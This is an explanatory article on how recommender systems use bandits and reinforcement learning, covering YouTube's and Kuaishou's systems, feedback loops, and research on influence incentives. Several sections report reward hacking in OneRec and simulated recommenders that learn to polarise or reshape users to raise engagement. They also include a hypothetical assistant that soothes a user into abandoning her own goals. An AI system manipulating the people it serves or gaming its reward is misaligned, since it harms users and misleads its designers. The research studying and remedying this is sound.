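The probabilities in a feed's ranking score come from records of how people responded to earlier recommendations. Many recommender systems use these records to predict only the response to the next item. Contextual bandits also optimise only for the next response, but they sometimes show an item to collect data about it. Reinforcement learning can take into account a whole visit or a series of visits.

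### Predicting the next response

A network predicts a person's response to a candidate item from their history, such as recent videos and the time spent on each, the item itself, and details such as the time of day. It outputs the probabilities used in the ranking score. Large platforms often retrain the network continuously as new logs arrive. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a fast *retrieval* model picks candidates from the whole catalogue and a slower ranking model orders them.

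A predictor of this kind learns about a video only from people who were shown it. Suppose 12% of viewers would click on a new video and 10% would click on an established one. The new video has a 28% chance of getting no clicks in its first ten showings. If that happened, a system that always shows the video with the best record would stop showing the new one and never collect the data that could correct the mistake. Real networks also use data from similar older videos to predict clicks on a new one, which makes such mistakes less common but doesn't rule them out.

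### Bandits that explore

A contextual bandit takes in the same information and also tracks how much evidence it has about each item. It can update after every response or every batch of responses. It chooses items by balancing *exploitation*, showing what has done well, against *exploration*, showing what it has little evidence about.

One common method is Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933. In its simplest form, the program counts the clicks and non-clicks for each item. Before each recommendation, it draws a random click rate for every item from the range that the counts make plausible, then shows the item with the highest draw. After ten showings without a click, the new video's draw still exceeds 10% about 31% of the time, so the program continues to show it sometimes. After 40 showings without a click, the draw exceeds 10% only about 1% of the time. Another method, the upper confidence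 bound (UCB), ranks items by their observed click rate plus a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the program has shown the item.

Companies have used bandit algorithms to choose news stories and advertisements. The drawback of exploration is that some people who see an untested item will dislike it.

### YouTube's REINFORCE recommender

Reinforcement learning credits a recommendation with what the user does afterwards as well as with the immediate click. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an early large-scale example at YouTube. Newer systems use different networks, but they still have to learn from data that earlier systems collected.

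REINFORCE is a basic form of the policy gradient. YouTube's version represented a user's state as a list of numbers, computed from the sequence of videos the person had watched and the page, device and time. It then computed a probability for each of several million videos and passed a selection to a separate ranking model, which also received candidates from many other programs. A video that nobody clicked received no reward. A clicked video received a reward based on the user's activity over the next four to ten hours, so a video that led to an evening of viewing scored higher than one after which the viewer closed the app. The model trained continuously on logs less than a day old.

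Those logs came mostly from older versions and from other recommenders, but the policy gradient assumes that the current policy chose the actions. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulation with ten videos, worth from 1 to 10 points. The old system showed lower-value videos more often, with the worst shown ten times as often as the best. A learner that does not correct for this ends up choosing each video in proportion to its value multiplied by how often the old system showed it. That product is the same for the best video (10 × 1) and the worst (1 × 10), so each gets 4.5% of the recommendations, and the learner recommends the mediocre videos in between most often.

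The remedy is *off-policy correction*, which gives each record an *importance weight*:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}\; R\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here R is the return, π is the new policy's probability of recommending video a in state s, and β is the old system's probability of doing the same. If the new policy would show a video 10% of the time and the old system showed it 1% of the time, each record of that video gets a weight of ten. In the simulation, the corrected learner settles on the best video regardless of how the old system behaved.

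In practice the correction is approximate. YouTube had not recorded the old systems' probabilities, so the engineers trained a second output of the network to estimate them. Calculating the exact weight would also mean multiplying the ratios for every later recommendation in the sequence. Ten ratios of 2 multiply to 1,024, and ten of one half to about 0.001, so a few records would far outweigh the rest. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current recommendation and capped it at about 20. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%, possibly because the model learned too much from a few records that happened to have high rewards.

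Without the later ratios, the correction ignores how a new policy would change the rest of the visit. Matveev and colleagues keep several of these ratios in a music recommender and estimate a higher total reward per session. They tested this only on stored data, with a model simulating listeners' responses.

YouTube's engineers also had to account for pages showing many videos at once. The standard correction puts nearly all the probability on the single best video, so they trained the policy on the chance that a video appears at least once in K draws. If π is the video's probability in a single draw, that chance is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ, and using it multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K at 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for a video with almost no probability, 3.3 at a probability of 10% and 0.08 at 30%. Training therefore raises a good video's probability until the video is almost certain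 to appear on the page, and then leaves room for others.

The live tests gave these results:

| Change | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on exploratory data | +0.07% | not reported |
| Standard off-policy correction | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Top-K correction | +0.85% | −0.16% |

To explore, the engineers drew some videos from among those the model already rated highly, because picking at random would probably have produced inappropriate recommendations. Only 5% of users received these recommendations in the test, which may explain the small gain. The standard correction nearly tripled the share of candidates from outside the old system's top picks. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that each improvement became the baseline for the next test, so the gains cannot be added together.

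The number of videos viewed rose by 0.53%, but viewing time did not change significantly. Chen and colleagues took the rise as a sign that people enjoyed the service more, but people may instead have abandoned more videos early. The tests also provide little evidence about the value of looking ahead, because the models for both groups in each test used the same reward over four to ten hours. They do show that correcting for old data helped.

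### Training on return visits

Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, describe a system that ran on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and learned directly from return visits. Its reward was based on the time between the end of one visit and the start of the next, and training tried to minimise that time. Its action was a set of eight ranking weights, which it chose again for each user every time the app requested another six videos. Most feeds use weights that the company has fixed in advance.

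Retention is difficult to use as a reward because it is observed hours or days later, after dozens of recommendations that might each have contributed to it. Discounting at every request by the factor of 0.95 that Kuaishou used would reduce the signal to 8% of its size over a visit of 50 requests. Cai and colleagues therefore applied the discount only between visits.

Whether people return also depends on things unrelated to the videos, such as the news or the weekend. To reduce this noise, the program divides the actual time between visits by the predicted time, so the system gets no extra reward when a user who always returns within the hour does so again. Heavy and light users have such different habits that the engineers trained a separate policy for each group. They also added watch time and interactions to the objective, because a reward that comes only at the end of a visit gives the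 system too little to learn from.

The live test compared the new system with a standard method of searching for good ranking weights. After about 100 days, users of the new system opened the app 0.45% more often, and the number of daily users was 0.2% higher. The share of users returning the next day rose by 0.053%, and the share returning after a week by 0.063%. These changes are small, but Kuaishou considers a 0.01% change in retention statistically significant. Most of the gain came between days 80 and 100, so a test lasting the usual few weeks would have missed it.

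The live test can't show how much of this came from the retention reward, because the system also trained on immediate engagement. In a simulator built from public data, simulated users returned after an average of 1.96 days with a version that learned only from return times, compared with 2.01 days with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With the full system, the average was 1.89 days.

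Other companies avoid the delay by rewarding early signs that a user will return. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, looked for such signs. Its engineers studied people who had visited on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to visit on three or more days in each of the following two weeks. The engineers trained a model to predict, from one day's behaviour, which people would become regular visitors in this way. Given one person who did and one who did not, the model correctly picked the one who did 65–70% of the time.

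Pinterest's engineers found that saving images and exploring related ones predicted regular use. Clicking a lot and sampling many topics predicted less regular use once the engineers controlled for how many images each person had seen, although the unadjusted relationship was positive. Pinterest's ranking now gives an image credit for the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow later in the visit. Rewarding the downloads and screenshots raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1% in a live test.

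A second signal, closing an image within a second of opening it, was less reliable. When Pinterest began to penalise images that people closed this quickly, overall engagement rose, but a longer measurement showed that less active users were visiting and engaging less. Further analysis suggested that a shorter limit suited these users, so the engineers reduced it to half a second. In the next test, which lasted a month, retention moved in the right direction for both regular and less active users, and total time spent rose by 0.35%. The original penalty had tracked dissatisfaction reasonably well among regular users but badly among the rest, a difference hidden by the overall average.

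Wang and colleagues argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, and that longer sessions lead users to return sooner. They acknowledge that the evidence for this is only observational, and keen users would do all three anyway. The live tests are better evidence that the rewards bring people back, but they don't show that people get more out of their visits.

### Generative recommenders

Since 2025, several companies have replaced the separate retrieval and ranking stages with a single network that generates recommendations much as a language model generates text. Kuaishou's OneRec is the best-known example. It identifies each video by three tokens, ordered from broad to specific, and recommends a video by generating its tokens in that order.

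According to the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the network first learns to predict the next video a user will watch from their profile and viewing history. It trains on about 18 billion examples a day, taken from records of what people watched. Because an older recommender produced those records, the network learns to copy that recommender's choices. Reinforcement learning is meant to improve on them. For 1% of users, the network generates 512 candidate videos each, a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The program that generates candidates receives the updated parameters every 1,000 steps.

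The reward model combines a user's predicted clicks, likes, viewing and other responses into one number, the P-Score. It learns how to combine them for each user, whereas X's ranking uses a fixed formula. Engineers still decide how much each kind of response counts in training.

Kuaishou tested OneRec for a week on 5% of the traffic of its main app and the lighter Kuaishou Lite, which together have 400 million daily users. On its own, OneRec roughly matched the older system, with users spending 0.01% more time in the main app and 0.06% more in Lite. When the reward model also selected the best of the generated videos, time rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, and a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.05% and 0.08%. In a separate comparison, reinforcement learning with the P-Score added 0.26% and 0.22% to time in the app. Most of the gain in time may therefore come from choosing among many candidates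 rather than from changing the policy.

The report describes several cases where the reward and the engineers' aims diverged:

- In one experiment the reward was the predicted chance of viewing. Training the policy on its own latest output raised the predicted score by 5.6%, but time in the app hardly changed. The engineers attribute this to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".
- In the same series of experiments, people watched for longer but saw roughly 14% fewer videos than with the older system. Reinforcement learning explains little of this. In one comparison the fall was 12.8% without it and 15.1% with it.
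- Reinforcement learning made more than half of the generated identifiers invalid, meaning that they matched no video. Lowering the probability of poor recommendations had also lowered the probability of many valid ones. An extra reward for valid identifiers brought the valid share to 95%.
- OneRec showed more videos from content farms, which recut and repost existing material. The engineers reduced the reward for these videos whenever their share passed a limit. This cut their exposure by 9.6% and left viewing time stable.

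The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on real viewing instead of a model's prediction. The system compares how long someone played a video with how long the same person played others of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of each batch earn +1, videos the user marks as disliked earn −1, and the rest earn nothing. Comparing videos of similar length prevents the system from earning more just by recommending longer ones.

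The engineers compared this reward with the reward model in live tests. The figures below are for the main app, relative to the first OneRec.

| | Reward model | Playing time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Forwards | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% |

Time in the app is almost the same in all three columns, but the reward model produced far more comments and forwards, so the choice of reward changed what people did more than how long they stayed. Real feedback removes the reward model's errors, but a video that people keep watching and later regret still earns +1, which weakens the report's argument that real feedback avoids reward hacking.

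In the main test, the second version increased time spent by a further 0.47% in the main app and 0.74% in Lite. Its engineers acknowledge that they wrote the rule connecting playing time to long-term value, and that the model does not optimise long-term value directly. Matveev and colleagues similarly argue that OneRec's training aligns it with its reward model without maximising long-term reward. OneRec's time horizon is shorter than that of YouTube's older and much smaller model, and so closer to that of a contextual bandit.

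Results from other generative recommenders also show that a higher reward score need not change what users do. In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), reinforcement learning improved some of the reward model's scores but produced no significant gain in a two-week live test. A version that limits updates to cases where the reward model seems reliable gained 0.27–0.43% on three engagement measures, although its test was later and lasted only a week. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a push notification recommender whose reward is based on what people watch after they tap, for much the same reason that YouTube moved from clicks to watch time.

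### Feedback loops

When Kuaishou let the second version of OneRec handle every request from a test group, likes rose by 13–15% and comments by 17–29%. Views of newly uploaded videos fell by 45% on the main app and 37% on Lite, though no part of the reward was designed to reduce them. A measure called cluster density rose by 12% and 8% respectively, which suggests that recommendations became more alike. The report calls these trends concerning but does not explain them.

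One possible cause is that a recommender's choices determine which items it gets data on. Suppose two videos are equally good, but the old system showed one of them nine times as often. By the rule from the YouTube simulation, a learner without off-policy correction will also show it nine times as often, and the next version will inherit the same imbalance from the new logs. If the system shows only its top choice, the other video disappears. Chen and colleagues call this a "rich get richer" effect, and it can happen without any change in users' tastes.

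A second loop runs through the users. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, model a person whose interest in an item changes each time the system shows it. Interest is a number μ, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^−μ), so an interest of zero means a 50% chance. A click raises interest by a small amount δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. The expected change per showing is therefore

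$$\delta\,(2p - 1)$$

where p is the chance of a click. This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so interest moves away from the middle in both directions and speeds up as it goes. With δ at 0.01, and ignoring chance fluctuations, 500 showings turn a 60% click rate into about 96% and a 40% click rate into about 4%. Jiang and colleagues call interest *degenerate* if it can move arbitrarily far from where it started. They prove that this happens under mild conditions: roughly, interest must have some chance of rising when it is above a threshold and of falling when it is below.

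They then simulated five recommenders that each picked five items at a time from a catalogue of 100, over 5,000 rounds. The value of δ varied between items and was negative for about half of them, so that clicks reduced interest, as when someone tires of a subject. One recommender picked items at random. Two were bandits, using Thompson sampling and UCB. The fourth, the "oracle", was given the user's exact interests and showed the five strongest. The fifth was given δ and always showed the items whose appeal would grow fastest with clicks. With every recommender except the random one, the recommendations and the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

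None of these programs' objectives included variety or narrowness. The oracle always recommended what the user most wanted at that moment, and it narrowed interests faster than the bandits because they used some of their recommendations to explore. Better predictions can therefore speed up this narrowing. The recommender that knew δ narrowed interests fastest and also collected the most clicks in the long run, because it gained from shifting the user's preferences.

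Exploration only partly counters the narrowing of users' interests. A little randomness in the oracle's choices sped up the narrowing by uncovering items whose appeal grew faster, though larger amounts slowed it. A supply of new items worked better, provided the recommender showed them. With five new items per round, interests stopped drifting to extremes under both bandits but not under the oracle, which had no reason to try anything new. If the same holds on real platforms, Kuaishou's fall in views of new videos matters more than its size suggests, because new videos interrupt the narrowing.

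The result depends heavily on how people respond to repetition. Jiang and colleagues also consider a simpler rule in which interest, μ, becomes (1 + k)μ + b after each showing. If k is positive, interest grows without limit. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at −b/k however often the system shows the item, as it might for someone who gets bored. Nobody can observe μ directly, so it is hard to say which case is more common. The model also treats items as independent. *Dynamic Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2022) objects that many recommenders infer a person's taste for one item from other people's responses to related ones.

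Evidence from real services is mixed on whether recommendations become less diverse over time. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of the film site MovieLens in which both the recommendations and the films people engaged with became less diverse, but also several studies of online news that found no such effect. Two of the newer generative recommenders broadened what people saw. The noise-robust system from 2026 showed items from more categories than before, and people clicked on more categories too. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender trained with guidance from several other models. In a test on the Chinese shopping site 1688 that ended in October 2026, views of and clicks on rarely shown products increased, and sales were 3.4% higher than with the site's existing generative recommender.

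## When changing the user raises the reward

The most successful recommender in the simulations by Jiang and colleagues started with information about how clicks would change a person's interests. A system trained to maximise later rewards as well as immediate ones can learn similar information from experience, because people who have become easier to please produce more reward. A system has an *influence incentive* when it can earn more reward by changing the person who supplies that reward.

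### A worked example

Suppose a feed can show a new user either balanced or extreme political content. Balanced content earns an average reward of 0.5 per session and leaves the user unchanged. Extreme content earns 0.3 in the first session, but it turns the user into someone who yields 0.8 in every later session. With a discount factor of γ, the returns are

$$G_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}, \qquad G_{\text{extreme}} = 0.3 + \frac{0.8\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

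| Discount factor | Balanced content | Extreme content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 79.5 |

A learner that maximises only immediate reward, such as a contextual bandit, picks balanced content. Extreme content earns 0.2 less reward in the first session and 0.3 more in each later one, so the loss equals the discounted gains when γ is 0.4. At higher values of γ, the learner earns more by changing the user, even though the reward still measures only engagement.

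The result depends on how quickly people change and how many of them leave. If the change took ten sessions at a reward of 0.3 instead of one, the learner would switch to extreme content only at a discount factor above about 0.91, so a learner with a factor of 0.9 would stay with balanced content. If the first extreme session instead drove away at least 35% or so of users for good, extreme content would no longer earn that learner more reward than balanced content.

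In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for a person who can change once and cannot change back. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without the change, a learner with a long enough horizon will cause the change. Any reward lost at first only affects how long the horizon has to be.

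### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Researchers can look for such incentives before training a system. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) represents a problem as arrows running from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to the agent's reward.

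Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) applied this method to news feeds in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. They imagine two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she is interested in politics and Bob because his friends were in the photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. A correct diagram therefore needs a hidden variable for each person's interests. A path from recommendations to reward runs through this variable, because recommendations can affect interests, interests affect later clicks, and clicks bring reward.

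Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates people's opinions as part of a policy for maximising long-term engagement. The path in the diagram shows only that a system could learn to do this. To decide whether a particular system does, they compare its policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations could not change anybody's preferences. If the two policies differ in any situation, the system is exploiting the incentive.

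Changing the user differs from an agent interfering with its own reward function, because a click earns the same reward before and after the user changes. Researchers had already proposed several solutions to that kind of interference, but most require that the hidden variable, here the user's interests, has no effect on what the system observes next. A recommender cannot meet that condition, because it learns from clicks, which depend on the user's interests.

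### Simulated recommenders that change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans then trained a recommender on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. In each run, it made 30 recommendations to one user, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source, and received a reward of 1 for every click. The discount factor was 0.999. At the start, the strongly left-wing user clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. The researchers also added a rule that each article from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to 75%. They based this on research in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

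The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each action in each state. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of a run showing centrist and left-wing articles, and the users' responses revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half it showed left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The polarisation rule did not apply to the centrist user, and the recommender followed that user's existing tastes. The same three phases emerged in tests on partisan users who had not appeared in training.

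Changing a user can increase total clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get about 12 clicks from a strongly left-wing user who never changed. If 16 right-wing articles were enough to bring that user to the 75% limit, those articles would get 1.6 clicks and the 14 left-wing articles that followed would get 10.5, for a total of 12.1. If the user changed faster, the total would be higher.

However, a much cruder policy earned similar rewards. It recommended at random for ten steps and then always chose the source with the best record so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly led to tampering when a safer policy would have earned about as much. Tampering also seems to have gained the recommender little. The comparison is imperfect, since about three of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side and slightly polarise a partisan user anyway.

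*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose preferences are directions, measured in degrees. A user gets more from an item the closer its direction is to their own. All the users start near 130 degrees, but the simulation makes their choices less random if their preferences move to around 80 degrees, and much less random around 270. A recommender can get more reward from users who choose predictably. The users also shift towards preferences they expect the feed to satisfy.

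A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement shifted most users' preferences into one narrow region. It earned 31% more engagement than a *myopic* recommender, which optimises only the next response. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The items users chose under the long-term recommender had slightly negative value when judged by the users' initial preferences.

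### How a short-sighted learner can acquire the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting the discount factor to zero, so that later rewards don't count, can fail to remove the problem. *Auto-induced distributional shift* is a change in a system's incoming data caused by its own behaviour. A recommender can cause it by altering people's interests, or by driving away those whose clicks are hardest to predict. Such shifts can also be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crash it predicted.

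They built a test in which an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. With a discount factor of zero, the agent should ignore the next round and defect. An agent trained with the basic policy gradient defected.

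The researchers then added *population-based training*, which developers use to tune settings such as the size of each update. It trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate scored better in these comparisons and were copied, so cooperation became common. The selection favoured behaviour that paid off later, even though each agent's own training still took no account of the future. Cooperation was more likely to spread when populations were larger and comparisons more frequent.

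Even without selection, Q-learning with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. This happened because an agent that usually repeats its last move gets most of its data from cooperating after cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting after defecting, which earns −0.5. In that data, cooperation looks about as good as defection, or better, although it earns less in any given round.

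Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Each article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and both the readers' interests and the mix of readers changed faster. Within a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually dominated. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training increased these changes only for those that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. For less accurate ones, it reduced them.

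Product development can involve similar selection. A company may train a recommender only on the next click, then run several versions for a month and keep the one with the most engagement. Each version serves the same users throughout the test, so it benefits if it changes them in ways that raise their engagement. The process as a whole may therefore still favour longer-term effects on users, even if the discount factor in the code is zero. Choosing between a handful of versions is much weaker than repeated selection among many, and the simulations do not show how often it favours versions that change people.

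### Which version of the person should count?

Removing all influence on users would not be a good goal either, since teachers and therapists are supposed to change people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that the deeper difficulty is deciding which preferences the system should serve. In their opening example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for junk food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might do best by soothing her worries about her health, leaving her content with a result that would have horrified her at the start.

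The worked example has the same ambiguity. At a discount factor of 0.9, extreme content has a return of 7.5 if we score each session by the user's reactions at the time. If we score every session by the user's original reactions, extreme content earns 0.3 per session and has a return of 3.0, which is less than the 5.0 for balanced content. If we score every session by the user's reactions after the change, the return is 8.0.

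Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight answers. The correspondence with existing practice in this table is approximate.

| Whose judgement counts | Similar existing method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Recommenders trained on long-term engagement | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | RLHF with ratings given afterwards | Ignores every earlier objection |
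| The person at the start | Learning a reward model once and then optimising it | Can lock people into their early views |
| The person they would have become without the system | Scoring by estimated "natural" preferences | Rules out helping people improve on that course, and can still change them |
| The person at each moment, provided the system does not alter how they develop | None | Often permits only doing nothing |
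| The person now, ignoring the future | Recommenders that predict the next click | Allows clickbait |
| One version chosen as correct | Correcting for known biases | Somebody has to choose it |
| Every version, so that the system acts only if none is worse off than without it | None | Often permits only doing nothing |

The example of Bob shows how the first few answers fail. Bob rates being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once he has seen some, he becomes a believer and rates them at +100. If each moment counts equally, the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so any system that looks at least three steps ahead converts him. If only his final opinion counts, converting him is best even when the system looks one step ahead. Using his initial opinion protects him if he starts as a sceptic, but if he starts as a believer, the system will keep him one and pull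 him back if he loses interest.

Serving a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he would then give each step a reward of −10.

The strictest answer avoids these outcomes by letting the system act only if no version of the person would have preferred it to do nothing. This still permits influence that all the versions welcome. But sceptical Bob and believing Bob disagree about everything the system could do, so under this rule it cannot do anything for either of them.

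Most readers will side with the sceptical Bob because of the story, not the numbers. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano practice, which a child resents at first and later loves, the same rewards fit a good teacher. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the structure of the problem may not be enough to identify the right objective. Even a designer who knew everybody's preferences and exactly how they would change would still have to decide which changes were legitimate. The researchers note that people manage to help one another without settling this question, and they hope AI systems can reach similarly acceptable compromises.

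### Remedies and their weaknesses

The simplest remedy is a short horizon. In the worked example, a system with any discount factor below 0.4 does not try to change the user, and a system trained over five steps cannot learn a plan that takes ten to work. However, some harmful influence raises the reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the feed less later, so a recommender with a short horizon will use it, while one with a longer horizon may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll, Foote and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Whether shortening the horizon helps therefore depends on whether the harm lowers later rewards. Lost trust lowers them because people click less, but making a user more extreme does not if the user also becomes more engaged.

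A second approach keeps the long horizon but penalises the system for shifting users' preferences away from how they would otherwise have developed. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues trained a network on records of what simulated users saw and chose, then used it to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. This lets a designer examine a policy's effects before releasing it. To estimate "natural" preferences, they predicted how preferences would develop if users received random recommendations. They then trained recommenders on the sum of three scores for the same choices, one each for the user's current, initial and natural preferences.

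| Recommender | Engagement at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The researchers obtained these figures using the true rules for how the simulated users changed. When they instead trained the penalised long-term recommender on their learned model of users, it did almost as well, with 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43. The learned model overestimated the unpenalised recommender's combined score, at 8.91 instead of the true 6.33, but it still ranked the policies correctly.

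The penalty worked in this setting, but it reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by 30%, to less than the ordinary myopic one achieved. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company such as Kuaishou, which cares about a 0.01% change in retention, would probably disagree. The researchers acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term recommender would manipulate people, and that their method needs a correct account of how preferences lead to choices.

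Random recommendations are also a doubtful standard for what is natural. They remove the recommender's choices but still reflect what people chose to make, so if most of a catalogue is sensational, a random feed will be too. In the simulation, "natural" preferences drifted in the opposite direction to the one in which the recommenders pushed people. A penalty for departing from these natural preferences applies equally to a feed that radicalises someone and one that introduces them to chemistry.

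Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the gain from changing people without rewarding the system for keeping them the same. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate manipulation, as with political beliefs. When training scores an action, it pretends that the delicate part will develop as it would have under some default behaviour:

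$$\text{score}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \gamma^k\, r(s_{t+k}, \bar z_{t+k})\Big]$$

Here s is everything that may respond to the action a, and z̄ is the course the delicate part would have taken by default. In the worked example, z̄ is the original user. Extreme content then scores 0.3 per session, or 3.0 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, so the learner chooses balanced content, which scores 5.0.

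Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent fetching an ice cream. The long way earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream melts. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in and takes the short way. With the path-specific objective, the agent scores the short way as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. A recommender with this objective would not try to make anybody extreme, but it would serve extreme content to people who had become extreme for some other reason.

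Farquhar and colleagues reran the news simulation of Krueger and colleagues with this objective. Readers' interests drifted more slowly, accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because people in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, and an accurate one caused more because it showed people the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive is therefore enough only when the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable because these already withstand pressure from many sides, but offer no proof.

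They also retested a remedy that Krueger and colleagues had proposed, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that another learner experiences the effects of its actions. The remedy had nearly eliminated the problem in the prisoner's dilemma test but had not worked in the news simulation. In the rerun, swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced drift, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, which increased drift. This may explain why the remedy had failed in the news simulation.

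Path-specific objectives are difficult to apply outside a simulation. No experiment on users can reveal how much of the reward over several steps came through changes in their preferences, so the designer needs a causal model and further assumptions. The simplest version plans as if users' preferences will stay as they are now. Kasirzadeh and Evans object to relying on a fixed model of someone's tastes, because a person who develops an interest in politics on their own would keep getting recommendations based on their old interests. Updating the model from behaviour brings back the problem of separating changes the person made on their own from those the system caused. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. Farquhar and colleagues treated readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, which is a debatable choice for a product that people may find hard to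 stop using.

### What audits of YouTube found

These simulations show what a learner does if people respond as the researchers assumed, and the assumptions conflict. In the news simulation, reading about a topic makes people like it more, but in the user tampering simulation, reading the other side's articles makes partisans keener on their own. A recommender that exploited one of these tendencies would gain nothing from people who had only the other. Real people may respond either way, depending on the person and the subject.

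Researchers have looked for evidence on YouTube more than on most platforms, because critics accused its recommendations of leading people down "rabbit holes" into extremism. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019) found that three political communities, ranging from the "Intellectual Dark Web" to the extreme "Alt-right", increasingly shared the same commenters. This fits the accusation, but people could have moved between the communities without recommendations. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) says later audits had mixed results and notes that researchers cannot use real users' browsing histories to separate the algorithm's role from people's own actions.

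In 2019 YouTube changed its system to recommend less borderline material. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) studied what people watched afterwards. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations they saw. Only 6% watched anything from a channel that experts had classed as extremist, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on such channels. Of the views on these channels, around 85% came from people who subscribed to at least one of them, and nearly half followed a link from outside YouTube. People who had expressed hostility towards women in a 2018 survey watched considerably more extremist videos.

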